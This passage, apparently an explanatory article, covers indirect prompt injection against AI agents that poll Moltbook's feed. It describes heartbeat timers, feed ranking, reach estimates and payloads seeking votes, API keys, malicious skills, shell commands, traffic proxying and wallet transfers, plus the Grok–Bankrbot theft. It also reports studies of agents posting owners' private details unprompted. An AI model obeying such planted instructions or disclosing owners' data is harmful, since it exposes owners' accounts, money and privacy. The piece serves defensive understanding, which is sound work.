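# Prompt injection through social feeds that AI agents read

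## Prompt injection and the agents that read forums

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude. The attacker puts instructions in ordinary language where the model will read them, and the model carries them out, although the person who runs the software never asked it to. The attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in the code.

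The attack becomes more serious when the model can act. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, and can act without a person approving each step. Its owner is the person who runs it and whose data, accounts and money it can reach. Since January 2026, many agents have been reading and writing on Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents. Agents on such a forum fetch and read a feed, which is a list of posts by many authors. A post in the feed can contain a payload, the part that instructs the reading agent to do something. It might instruct the agent to reveal information about its owner, move money or repost the text.

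### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces a continuation. The rest of an agent is an ordinary program that joins the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools and the owner's request into one text and passes it to the model. If the continuation contains a tool call in the agreed format, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

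Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarize the day's discussion on a forum. The agent fetches twenty posts and adds them to the model's input after the owner's request. The model then computes its next step from all of this text, including what strangers wrote. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the problem to the same quality that makes these models useful. They follow instructions in whatever text reaches them, and they cannot reliably rank those instructions by origin, because everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

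The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection", naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form ends up as part of a command to a database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model in ordinary use has no separate input for data.

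Developers already label outside text. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that the software, which runs most of Moltbook's agents, puts boundary markers around certain outside material and strips out character sequences that could pass for the start of a new speaker's turn. This blocks one trick, the forged message that appears to come from the owner. But training only makes the model likely to respect the markers. It may ignore an instruction inside them on one run and act on it on the next, whereas an operating system that denies a user access to a file does so every time. Newer models resist injection better, but OpenClaw's developers still advise owners to keep hard limits on what the agent can do.

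### What counts as indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe prompt injection in software that retrieves text on its own. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model connected to a search engine or a mailbox also receives text from people who have no access to the model. An attacker can plant instructions wherever the application is likely to retrieve text, and they named social media posts as one such place. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. In the Bing sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on a web page worked even when human visitors could not see them.

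Two of their observations bear directly on agents. First, processing untrusted text with such a system resembles running a stranger's program on one's own computer. Second, the attacker may not have to spell out the steps, since a model given only a goal can work out what to search for or whom to write to. Their evidence consists of demonstrations, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

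Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent may treat these instructions as orders even though its owner never gave them.

People most often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get around a model's restrictions, for example to get a recipe for a weapon, and the result embarrasses the company that made the model. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as the vendor's problem. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Greshake and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for the user's own attacks and call the remote kind "indirect," while Willison uses the plain term only for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

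A direct order from the owner is usually easy to distinguish from an injection. If an owner tells an agent to delete a folder and later regrets it, nobody has injected anything. Joining Moltbook is a harder case. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that an agent joins after its owner directs it to read a file of instructions on how to register and take part. The agent then follows instructions from someone else's website. This is mechanically the same process as an injection, and only the owner's consent makes it legitimate. The file's wording doesn't show that consent. The consent is also limited, because an owner who agrees to a registration routine has not agreed to whatever strangers post the week after.

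The definition also covers two less obvious cases. Greshake and colleagues describe people who copy a passage from a web page and paste it into a chatbot, unaware that it contains extra instructions. The owner delivers the payload but never meant to give the order, so this counts as injection. In the second case, a post quotes a malicious instruction to warn other agents about it, and an agent reading the post might act on the quoted line anyway. The author's good motive doesn't change the risk, and the definition depends on whether the owner gave the order.

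Ordinary malware is code that a computer executes, while an injected payload is text that has no effect until a model reads it and makes a tool call in response. If the model doesn't follow the payload's instructions, the attack fails. A payload can also lead an agent to download and run malware.

### Moltbook and the software its agents run on

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with communities, posts, comments and votes, but agents do the posting and people are supposed to only watch. Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr founded it, and Schlicht has boasted that he "didn't write one line of code" and had an AI generate the site. Meta agreed to buy it in March and took both founders into its AI division, according to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*. At the start of October 2026 the site was still running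 and claimed 2.92 million registered agents, of which it listed 214,000, or 7.3%, as verified and linked to a human. Exame cautions that these are the platform's own numbers and do not count active users.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines and connect to a model from a company such as Google or Anthropic. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. OpenAI has since hired its creator, Peter Steinberger.

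OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that the assistant can use its tools to run any shell command, read and write files, use network services and, if it has access to a messaging channel, send messages to anyone. On a standard single-owner installation, commands run on the owner's machine without an approval prompt, which the developers call a deliberate choice for convenience. They also close reports of prompt injection without further action unless the attack bypasses an access policy, login or sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can touch). They advise owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit in advance what it could then do.

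Configuration files are text files that OpenClaw loads into an agent's prompt at the start of each session, and the agent treats them as standing instructions. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists the main ones: AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for personality and limits, USER.md for facts about the owner, and MEMORY.md for long-term memory. The default text in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* sensibly tells the agent not to share private data with people the user didn't ask it to share with, and to ask before taking any public action the user didn't request. The model receives these rules as text alongside the posts, so they can influence how it responds to a payload but cannot block the payload. The template also tells the agent to record lessons in AGENTS.md or in a skill. The agent can therefore change its own standing instructions, and an attacker who controls what it "learns"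 may be able to change them too.

A heartbeat is a timer that makes an agent check a source and act without a request from its owner. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the version current in spring 2026, which started a full agent turn every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins) and told the agent to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. OpenClaw has since moved this function into its general scheduler. According to *Heartbeat migration*, the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md, and a new installation gets a scheduled job, "Proactive check", that normally runs every half hour. Little has changed for an attacker, because the agent still wakes 48 times a day with nobody watching. Moltbook's documentation recommends that agents return every 30 minutes to check notifications, answer comments, read the feed and vote. Other companies' agents have heartbeats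 too, and OpenAI's *Automations* covers "heartbeat-style" wake-ups for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A skill is an installable folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability. The folder contains a file called SKILL.md, and owners can write their own skills or download them from ClawHub, a public registry. OpenClaw's *Skills* advises owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before use. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the registry's scanners had failed to block.

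Malicious skills resemble both malware and prompt injection. The owner or the agent installs them, as with an infected program, but the harmful part may be only written instructions to the model. A skill must first be installed, whereas a post reaches the model as soon as the agent fetches the feed.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination of three capabilities in one agent the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into collecting the private data and sending it to them.

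In an invented example, someone posts on Moltbook about tomato seedlings and ends by asking every agent that reads the post to reply with the title of the next entry in its owner's calendar. While its owner is asleep or at work, an agent that manages a calendar starts a turn on its heartbeat and fetches the feed, which brings the post into the model's text (untrusted content). The model takes the last line for a task and calls the calendar tool, and the program adds the result, a dentist's appointment, to the text (private data). The model then writes a comment under the post that includes the word "dentist" (a way out). Nobody loses much here, but the steps would be the same if the poster had asked for the contents of a password file.

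The leak requires all three capabilities. An agent without access to the calendar has nothing to reveal, and one that never fetches the feed never reads the injected line. If the agent can't send anything out, the appointment stays on the owner's machine. Banning comments isn't enough to prevent that, because Willison points out that any web request can carry stolen data, including one that only loads an image. An agent that takes part in a forum has to read strangers' posts and publish its own, so the only capability its owner can realistically withhold is access to private data. But that access is why most people want a personal assistant.

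The pattern seems common, as Willison's list includes fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. No vendor can do that for owners who combine tools themselves, as OpenClaw invites its users to do. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a hypothetical case much like the tomato post, in which an agent researching a topic for its owner finds planted text in a search result, reads secrets from the machine and publishes them in a social media post. The company sells protection against such attacks, but each step uses a capability that OpenClaw's developers themselves describe.

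Willison's trifecta is a test for data theft and misses some other kinds of harm, so an agent that passes it may still put its owner's money at risk. A payload that tells an agent to transfer money needs untrusted content and a payment tool, but no private information has to leave. The same is true of a payload designed only to get itself reposted.

### Who writes the posts

Moltbook is presented as a network for agents, but a malicious post there is not necessarily the work of a malicious AI. Software publishes a post by sending a title, a text and the name of a community, together with the account's access key. A language model may have written the text, on instructions from its owner, who can choose the subjects and aims. Moltbook may also require a reverse captcha, a puzzle meant to prove that the poster is a machine. Passing it shows that software solved the puzzle, but not who wrote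 the post. Verification ties an account to a person through an email address and a message on X, but does not record who wrote each post either.

Soon after Moltbook launched, the security company Wiz found flaws that exposed private messages and login credentials. Human users could impersonate agents with those credentials, according to TechRadar's *Meta snaps up AI agent social network Moltbook*. Moltbook fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them.

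Exame analyzed 24,538 posts and found that ten accounts had written 52% of those in its June-to-September sample, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts during the first viral weeks. The magazine interprets this as a sign of heavy automation, not as evidence that agents decide for themselves what to publish. A payload on Moltbook may therefore come from a person with an access key, an agent whose owner told it to post the payload, or an agent that picked it up elsewhere, and the text of the post will seldom reveal which.

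## How a shared feed delivers one post to many agents

Moltbook stores posts, and each agent fetches a batch when its own timer goes off. An attacker therefore has to write a payload only once for many agents to fetch it.

### One heartbeat cycle, step by step

*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), published within days of the launch, describes how Moltbook's skill keeps agents coming back. Each agent adds an entry to its own checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and then regularly downloads a second file from Moltbook's website and follows whatever instructions it contains. The interval was four hours or more at launch. It was 30 minutes by the time of *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a field test by Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity.

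When the timer fires, OpenClaw sends the model a fixed prompt where the owner's message would normally go. The model works through the checklist and, at the Moltbook entry, downloads the site's file.

The agent then fetches posts. Zenity Labs found three requests for this in Moltbook's file. One returns the 15 newest posts from the communities and accounts the agent follows, another returns the 15 newest from the whole site, and the last returns the top 10 of the "hot" list, which is supposed to balance popularity against age. The program adds the results to the model's input, so up to 40 posts by strangers appear alongside the owner's instructions. The model can then comment, vote, publish a post of its own, open a link or do nothing.

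The owner normally sees none of this. According to OpenClaw's documentation from spring 2026, the program by default delivers heartbeat messages to no one, and its chat window hides both the prompt and the routine reply that nothing needs attention. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* that the session transcript may keep a record, but ordinary users may never open it. They also found that a heartbeat runs by default in the same session as the owner's conversation, so a post the agent fetched at night may still be in the text the model reads when the owner asks a question in the morning. OpenClaw can run heartbeats in a separate session, an option offered mainly to save money, since each run then uses 2,000 to 5,000 tokens instead of about 100,000.

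It is less clear how often a heartbeat includes the feed. The schedule suggested in Moltbook's file was to check private messages at every heartbeat but the feed only "every few hours (or whenever you're curious)". Zenity Labs, however, says that agents run the feed requests at every heartbeat. Owners can also set their own routine. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers wrote a seven-step checklist and scheduled it every 20 minutes, and each agent ran about 400 sessions in a week. The timer started the sessions, but the researchers restarted by hand those that ran into server or rate limits.

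### How a feed differs from an inbox or a web page

An attacker who works by email needs an address for every victim. Sending in bulk is easy, but each additional victim means another message that has to pass a spam filter and that the owner may notice.

An attacker who hides instructions in a web page needs no addresses, and any number of agents can read the page. But an agent usually finds the page while searching for an answer to its owner's question, so the attacker has to guess what owners will ask. Zhang and colleagues add that an agent answering a live question is likely to give its source, which the owner can then inspect and reject. When an agent reads something on a heartbeat, nobody has asked a question, and the agent may later repeat what it read without any trace of the source.

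The researchers rate six channels that agents commonly watch. They class email, workplace chat, calendar invitations and GitHub issues (bug reports and requests on a code-sharing site) as targeted, because the attacker must reach a particular user. They class social platforms and news feeds as passive. Agents are often exposed to social platforms, and attacks there require little of the attacker and are unlikely to be noticed by the agent's owner. Email is worse on one point, the severity of the damage, which they rate "critical" for email and "medium" for social platforms. All of these ratings are worst-case judgments about misinformation, not measurements.

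A channel works as a feed when one post reaches readers whom the attacker did not pick and who did not ask for the text. A mailing list looks like email but works as a feed, because a single message reaches every subscriber and agents that monitor their inboxes will read it unprompted. An ordinary web page becomes a feed if many agents check it on a timer. A private message on Moltbook works like an email because it has one addressee.

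### What magnifies the risk

A malicious post on Moltbook is dangerous partly because the feed shows it to many agents and can show it to the same agents repeatedly, depending on its ranking. The agents' timed polling, shared software and access to tools add to the danger, but these would exist without the forum.

Polling affects every channel an agent watches. The sample checklist in OpenClaw's documentation begins with the owner's inboxes, and Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes timers for another agent program that can fire as often as every 60 seconds. An agent that checks email this way reads a malicious message with as little supervision as it would a malicious post.

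An agent's tools do the same damage whatever route the payload took. Security researchers worry about a forum that would merely annoy human readers because the agents reading it have these tools. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, calls the feed an "unauthenticated control plane". A control plane is the part of a network that issues orders to the rest. Anyone can write to the feed, and the machines that read it can run shell commands.

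Because OpenClaw agents share software, a payload that works on one has a fair chance of working on the next. Moltbook also shows agents many of the same posts. Zenity Labs found that a new account's feed came mostly from a few large communities, above all the general one. These had more than 100,000 subscribers each, while most others had between a handful and about 1,300. However, the agents do not all use the same model, and a payload that works on one model may fail on another. Zenity Labs could not find out which models other people's agents were running.

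Ranking is the least obvious of these factors. A "hot" list normally gives a post credit for votes and for being recent. The simulated forum in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) uses a version adapted from Reddit's. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the score is

log₁₀(net votes) + (time of posting in seconds) / 800

plus a constant. Ten times as many votes are therefore worth 800 seconds of freshness. A post with 1,000 net votes ranks level with a voteless post published 40 minutes later, so nothing stays on top for long. The researchers also added random noise to the scores separately for each agent, to keep all of them from crowding onto the same post.

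Moltbook's list had no such variation and hardly changed when Zenity Labs looked. Some posts had held leading positions for more than 17 days. Agents kept fetching them, which the team thinks explains comment counts between 43,000 and 113,000. Votes didn't accumulate this way, because a second vote from the same agent cancels its first. An agent that kept fetching such a list would be exposed repeatedly to any payload near the top. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports Gini coefficients of 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts in the site's first 12 days, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means total concentration.

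### The limits that Zenity Labs met

Zenity Labs tried to get agents to open a harmless link, and over 1,000 did within a week, but the team had more trouble than expected getting seen. The 17-day-old posts date the work to mid-February 2026 at the earliest, and Moltbook may have changed its rules and ranking since.

Moltbook deliberately restricted posting. A new account could post once every two hours on its first day and once every 30 minutes after that. Reposting the same or nearly the same text led to a 24-hour suspension the first time and a week-long suspension the second. Zenity Labs ran into this rule when it tried to reuse a post that had done well.

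Other obstacles were faults in the site. The "hot" list was frozen, and the team calculated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to enter the top 10. New posts could still appear in the list of newest posts, but automated cryptocurrency spam was arriving in the general community every few seconds and pushing everything else down. Posting in smaller communities didn't help much, because the same spam buried those posts in the combined feed.

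The deliberate limits slowed Zenity Labs but didn't stop it, because they apply to accounts and accounts are easy to create. By using several accounts and changing the wording each time, the team could publish steadily. The duplicate rule may or may not compare posts from different accounts, which would matter for a payload that its readers copy. The team varied its wording even across accounts, which suggests it thought the rule might.

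The accidental limits could disappear at any time. If Moltbook cleaned up the spam, every remaining post, including malicious ones, would stay visible longer. If it repaired the "hot" list, new posts could again reach the top. Either change would improve the forum for readers but also make it more effective for injection.

### How many agents see one post

A simple formula gives a rough idea of a post's reach. Suppose that N agents each check the feed every T minutes, at moments spread evenly over the interval, and that a post stays on the list they fetch for w minutes. Each agent then has a probability of w/T of checking while the post is there, so the expected number of readers is

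N × w / T

as long as w is shorter than T. When w reaches T, every agent has seen the post, and any further time only adds repeat readings. For 1,000 active agents the formula gives:

| Minutes visible (w) | Readers if agents check every 30 minutes | Readers if agents check every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 4 |
| 5 | 167 | 21 |
| 10 | 333 | 42 |

All three inputs are uncertain. The figure of 1,000 agents is a round number close to the count of distinct IP addresses that visited the link. Zenity Labs treats that count as a lower bound, but it also says it saw hundreds of agents, far fewer than Moltbook's public figures suggest.

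Its figures for visibility also vary. In one place an ordinary post stays among the 15 newest for less than a minute, and in another it stays visible for five to ten minutes. Traffic could explain the difference, since w is roughly the length of the list times the gap between new posts. A list of 15 turns over in a minute if a new post arrives every four seconds, and in five to ten minutes if one arrives every 20 to 40 seconds. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) reports 119,677 posts in Moltbook's first archived week, or about one every five seconds, which would make w about 76 seconds for the site-wide list.

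The interval between checks is the hardest detail to determine. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) gives the usual setting as four hours or more, and most accounts in its data posted at irregular times. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 99 of the 100 most active accounts acted irregularly, with median gaps under four minutes. But these gaps are between posts and comments, and outsiders can't see when an agent checks the site without posting or commenting. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for an agent to run off schedule, such as a mention by another agent, a rate limit or a closed laptop.

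These differences matter because agents that check often add far more readers than the average interval suggests. If a post is visible for five minutes, and 900 agents check every four hours while 100 check every five minutes, the average interval is 216.5 minutes and the formula gives 23 readers. Calculating each group separately gives 19 readers from the slow group and all 100 from the fast one, for a total of 119.

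The assumption that agents check at evenly spread moments holds up better. Eziz looked for a common four-hour rhythm in 220,461 events from the first week and found a value of 0.03 on a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (everyone at the same moment). The test didn't cover a half-hour cycle, and it also used only what agents posted. Clustering wouldn't change the average reach of a post published at a random time, but some posts would reach many agents at once and others almost none.

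The formula also covers only a single post, while an attacker can publish many. If each post stays on the list for five minutes and agents check every half hour, an agent has a 5/6 chance of missing any one post. At least one of ten posts published at random times would still reach about 838 of 1,000 agents, which helps explain how a campaign with such brief visibility could reach so many. The formula also stops counting once a post leaves the list, although agents can still find it through the "hot" list. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), a 10-hour-old post draws new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. If that pattern held exactly, a post would gain as many comments between its 10th and 100th hour as between its first and 10th.

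The formula counts every agent that fetches a post, whether or not the post affects it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with false claims, not instructions, on a private copy of Moltbook. When the heartbeat directed an agent to the planted post and the user later explicitly asked it to save useful findings, the agent wrote the claim into its long-term memory in 91.1% of runs. When the post was one of 20, the share fell to 28.9%. All the agents ran on one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the size of the drop may differ for other models, but surrounding posts can make a model less likely to act on a post as well as push that post off the list.

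### Altering posts that agents already read

All these limits apply to someone who has to publish a new post, but for a short time at the end of January 2026 an attacker could have edited existing posts instead. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the flaw that exposed private messages and credentials soon after the launch also let anyone on the internet write to the site's database. Moltbook's first repairs closed off the sensitive records but left posts open to changes, which Wiz proved by replacing the title and text of a live post with a test message. Moltbook blocked write access 13 minutes after Wiz discovered this, in the early hours of February 1.

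An attacker with that access could have inserted a payload into a well-known account's post at the top of the site without changing its votes. Posting limits, the duplicate rule and spam would have made no difference. In the formula, w would have grown from minutes to hours or days, long enough for nearly every active agent to fetch the post. Wiz does not report that anyone did this, but says the open access casts doubt on all content from the period. Roytburg (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that potentially millions of agents could have acted on such a post. That is probably too high, since Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents.

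The instruction file that agents download from Moltbook's website is an even more direct route. Agents' own checklists direct them to fetch and follow it, so they don't choose it from a list. Willison worried at launch about what would happen if the site's owner turned malicious or someone broke into the site, and Irregular later raised the same concern about whoever maintains it. Wiz showed that it could change posts, but not that it could change this file. A change to the file would reach every agent that still follows the routine by its next check, whether that came after half an hour or four hours.

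## What planted instructions ask an agent to do

An attacker who plants instructions can use only what the agent already has or can obtain, such as a forum account, a file of passwords, a command line or a wallet. The harm from the same post may therefore range from none to severe, depending on the agent that reads it.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) sorts injections along nine dimensions, including whether a person can see the text and whether it takes effect only under certain conditions. Those features matter to someone building a filter, but a list of the harms that attackers want is more useful to an owner deciding what to connect to an agent.

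| Harm sought | What the agent does after reading | What it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, follows, reposts | Sends a request to the forum with its own access key | A forum account |
| Keys or private data | Looks up the information and puts it in a comment, message or web request | Access to the data and any way to send text out |
| A new skill or a command | Downloads a file or runs a command on the owner's machine | A command line, or permission to write files |
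| The agent's model traffic | Changes the address to which it sends its requests to the model | Permission to edit its own settings |
| A payment | Signs a transfer with a wallet tool, or builds such a tool first | A wallet key, or an account with a service that signs transfers |

The first four rows cover the malicious posts described in *When Agents Talk* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. Its staff collected posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and used a language model to pick out the harmful ones, and a security specialist checked those the model had labelled malicious. From these, 10a Labs described five recurring types: manipulating engagement, stealing credentials, injecting skills or instruction files, running commands on the owner's machine, and installing a proxy (a server that relays someone else's traffic). The company doesn't claim the list is complete, and it did not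 measure whether any agent complied.

### Votes and account actions

Any agent on Moltbook can vote, follow and post, because it holds an access key for its account. 10a Labs found posts that used fake blocks of system text, or plain orders, to make readers upvote, follow or repost. One post marked as urgent supplied a ready-made request for three upvotes and told readers to send it with their own keys. 10a Labs classes this as credential theft, although the request appears to go to Moltbook and not to the attacker, who can use the key without seeing it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone induces an intermediary to misuse its authority on their behalf (Boots, 2026, *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*).

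An attacker can collect seemingly harmless votes from agents to push a later payload up the "hot" list. An instruction to repost can make the payload copy itself, so it could spread as a worm.

Some payloads target the agent's own account. The security company Permiso set up an OpenClaw agent named Rufio to hunt for threats to agents and their owners. According to Permiso's *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem*, Rufio began posting warnings on Moltbook and almost immediately received replies containing injections. One, from an account using the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instructed Rufio to delete its account. An agent can obey such an order without special tools, and if it does, the attacker silences a critic.

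### Keys and private data

Theft of secrets follows the route that Willison's trifecta describes: the agent reads the payload, looks up the data and sends it out. Looking up the data is easy for OpenClaw agents. Permiso notes that owners give them credentials for email, Slack and calendars, typically stored in plain-text configuration files. An agent that can read files can read these credentials. Someone who obtains the Slack credential can write to colleagues in the owner's name, and someone with access to the owner's email can read any password-reset messages that arrive there.

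In one post that 10a Labs quotes, the author remarked that its human shares API keys all the time, then asked readers for theirs. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to prove which account it acts for. Other posts disguise the request as a procedure, such as an identity check, a security audit or the "verification" of an agent or a wallet. The attackers usually want the key to the agent's forum account or its model provider. An owner can cancel a stolen key and get a new one, but cannot do that with a leaked diagnosis or home address.

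### Skills and commands

10a Labs separates posts that persuade an agent to add a skill or instruction file from posts that make it run a command. Both usually begin with the agent fetching something from a stranger's server. A command runs once, though it may leave malware behind, whereas a skill stays on the machine and the agent can read it again in later sessions.

One post asked for beta testers for a new skill and gave a command that saved a remote file into the folder of the agent's Moltbook skill. Another invited agents to help build a "hospital" and gave a one-line command for joining, which would have run a script from an unknown server. A third promised "citizenship" in MoltGov after three minutes of setup. 10a Labs describes the package behind it as malware that steals API keys and enrolls the machine in a botnet, a network of computers under an attacker's control. A single payload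 can thus serve several of the purposes in the table.

A payload is most powerful when it gets the agent to run a command, because the command can do whatever the agent's user account on the machine allows. Irregular lists account takeover, unauthorized spending and destructive changes to files or infrastructure among the possible results.

Attackers can also publish a skill and wait for people or agents to install it. Permiso found a weather skill on ClawHub that worked as advertised while sending the user's credentials elsewhere. Two trading skills from another group had 377 confirmed downloads in total, though this doesn't show that anything was stolen. One of them tried to use the agent to get its human owner to download and open a program.

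Attackers appear to be after credentials most often. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 skills that hid a harmful payload behind a harmless description, and classified the primary goal of 35 (43%) as stealing credentials or other secrets. In one case the payload ran during installation, before the user had given the agent any task.

### Model traffic

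An OpenClaw agent usually depends on a model in a company's data center, so everything in its prompt, including the contents of files it has opened, leaves the owner's machine. 10a Labs found posts that encouraged agents to send this data through a stranger's server, usually with a promise of lower costs or special access. One post advertised free use of an expensive Claude model as a gift to all agents and supplied the settings to paste in.

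After the change, the agent may seem to work normally, since the stranger's server can pass each request to a real model and return the answer. But the stranger can now read every prompt and, as 10a Labs warns, alter the replies. Altered replies are the greater danger because OpenClaw acts on the tool calls they contain, so whoever writes them controls the agent's tools. Even a model trained to resist injection offers no protection, because the attacker can replace its answers on the way back.

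Some owners choose such relay services to save money, which is not an attack because they consented. Whether joining Moltbook is an attack also depends on the owner's consent.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* describes a narrower version of the same trick, in which a skill sent all its own network requests through an unencrypted proxy named in the skill's text. The proxy's operator could see what the skill sent, but not the rest of the agent's traffic.

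### Payments

10a Labs' five types do not include payments, but its clusters of malicious posts contain wallet phishing, donation appeals and "drainer" contracts, which empty the wallet of anyone who approves them. Much of this is common cryptocurrency fraud that could target people as easily as agents. There is also little sign that Moltbook posts have caused payments. *Form Without Function* sampled transactions mentioned in posts and found that several had taken place well before the posts appeared.

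Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an attempt on agents' wallets that ran across several threads. It began with emotional bait, a post in which an account said that its human abused it and that it would take revenge by sharing the human's private key for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Anyone with such a key can spend the money it protects. Zenity Labs found this bait less engaging than posts about AI consciousness, but suspects the attacker was looking for agents with cryptocurrency skills.

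Agents read the bait and the same account's other threads, which contained the payload, and responded in various ways. The payload opened with an invented tag that labelled the text after it as critical instructions, so that a model might mistake that text for a message from the system. OpenClaw removes character sequences that imitate a real change of speaker, but it would probably not remove an invented tag.

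The long passage after the tag told the agent to create a skill for transferring cryptocurrency, with the confirmation setting switched off, so the tool would send money without first asking the owner. Having the agent build the tool could extend the attack to agents that have no payment skill, though they would still need a wallet key or a signing service.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), GPT-5 often responded to injected instructions by asking for more details, even when the payload told it not to ask questions. The attacks usually depended on the agent acting alone, so asking was enough to stop them.

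Some agents recognized the attack and warned others in the comments. One posted a detailed analysis, and another pointed out that the payload could spread like a worm. These warnings help only the agents that read the comments.

Zenity Labs documents an attempted attack that would have worked only if an agent moved from the bait to the other threads, obeyed the payload, wrote the skill and had funds it could reach. Nobody has verified that the attack took any money, and Zenity Labs does not claim to know who created the posts or how they were coordinated. A web search for the invented tag turned up similar posts, so more than one account used the method.

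### A transfer that went through

A public post did lead to a real transfer a few months later, though on X rather than Moltbook. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, gives a wallet to every X account that interacts with it, including the account of xAI's chatbot Grok. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that on May 4, 2026, Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $155,000 and $200,000, from Grok's wallet to a stranger.

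The attacker reportedly prepared the theft by sending Grok's wallet a membership token that extended its transfer rights, then posted a message in Morse code for Grok to translate. Grok's public reply contained the decoded order, addressed to Bankrbot, which carried it out. Grok did only what a user had asked, but Bankrbot wrongly treated text from Grok's account as a decision by the wallet's owner.

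CryptoSlate could not see the original message, which its author had deleted, and pieced the sequence together from other posts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also reports most of the steps as alleged. The transfer is on a public ledger, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classes it as harm that happened. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had come back. He also said that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of chain, but that the rule was lost in a rewrite.

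Bankrbot already had the wallet and permission to spend from it, so it needed no new skill. That probably explains much of the difference between this case and the one on Moltbook.

### Disclosure without a command

Agents also reveal their owners' details when nobody tells them to. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 10,659 Moltbook agents whose owners had linked an X account. In the site's first week, 34.6% of these agents published at least one post containing personal information about the owner that did not appear in the agent's public profile. Such posts made up 14.0% of the total. Three quarters of them mentioned the owner's work, 12.2% mentioned money and 2.4% mentioned health.

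A language model did the sorting, and when two of the researchers checked a sample of its high-confidence findings, 12% were wrong. Some owners may have wanted the information published, and some of it may be invented. But 47.4% of the posts that disclosed information were negative or mocking about the owner, which few owners would have requested.

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) tested how conversation affects such disclosures. They built a forum modelled on Moltbook, with 124 communities and 2,533 agents whose personalities came from real Moltbook introductions. Each agent had an invented owner with about 97 private details, covering health, finance, employment and seven other areas. The agents ran on GPT-5 or one of its two smaller versions and used the forum for 25 simulated days. Another model then compared all 111,209 posts and replies with the owners' profiles.

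A little over 2% leaked private information. Replies leaked 12.8% of the time after a reply that leaked, and 1.6% of the time after one that didn't. The paper reports this as an eightfold increase in its abstract and results but as 5.1 times in its introduction, and doesn't explain the difference. The subject of the thread may account for some of the increase, since more than 16% of items in the introductions community leaked, compared with under 2% in communities about memory and agent tools. Two leaking replies in a row may only mean that both agents were answering an invitation to introduce themselves.

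In a second experiment, the researchers froze the forum and let one agent at a time use it. They planted posts in which fictitious agents casually shared details about their humans, and gave each post 1.2 times as many upvotes as the most popular one in its community. The posts contained no commands. The number of planted posts had five levels, from none to one in every community. The researchers also varied the owner profile (ten options), the limit on tool calls (five options), whether the agent's instructions told it to keep private information to itself, and whether it started out subscribed to communities that matched its owner's interests. They ran each of seven models once on every combination, for 1,000 runs per model and 7,000 in all.

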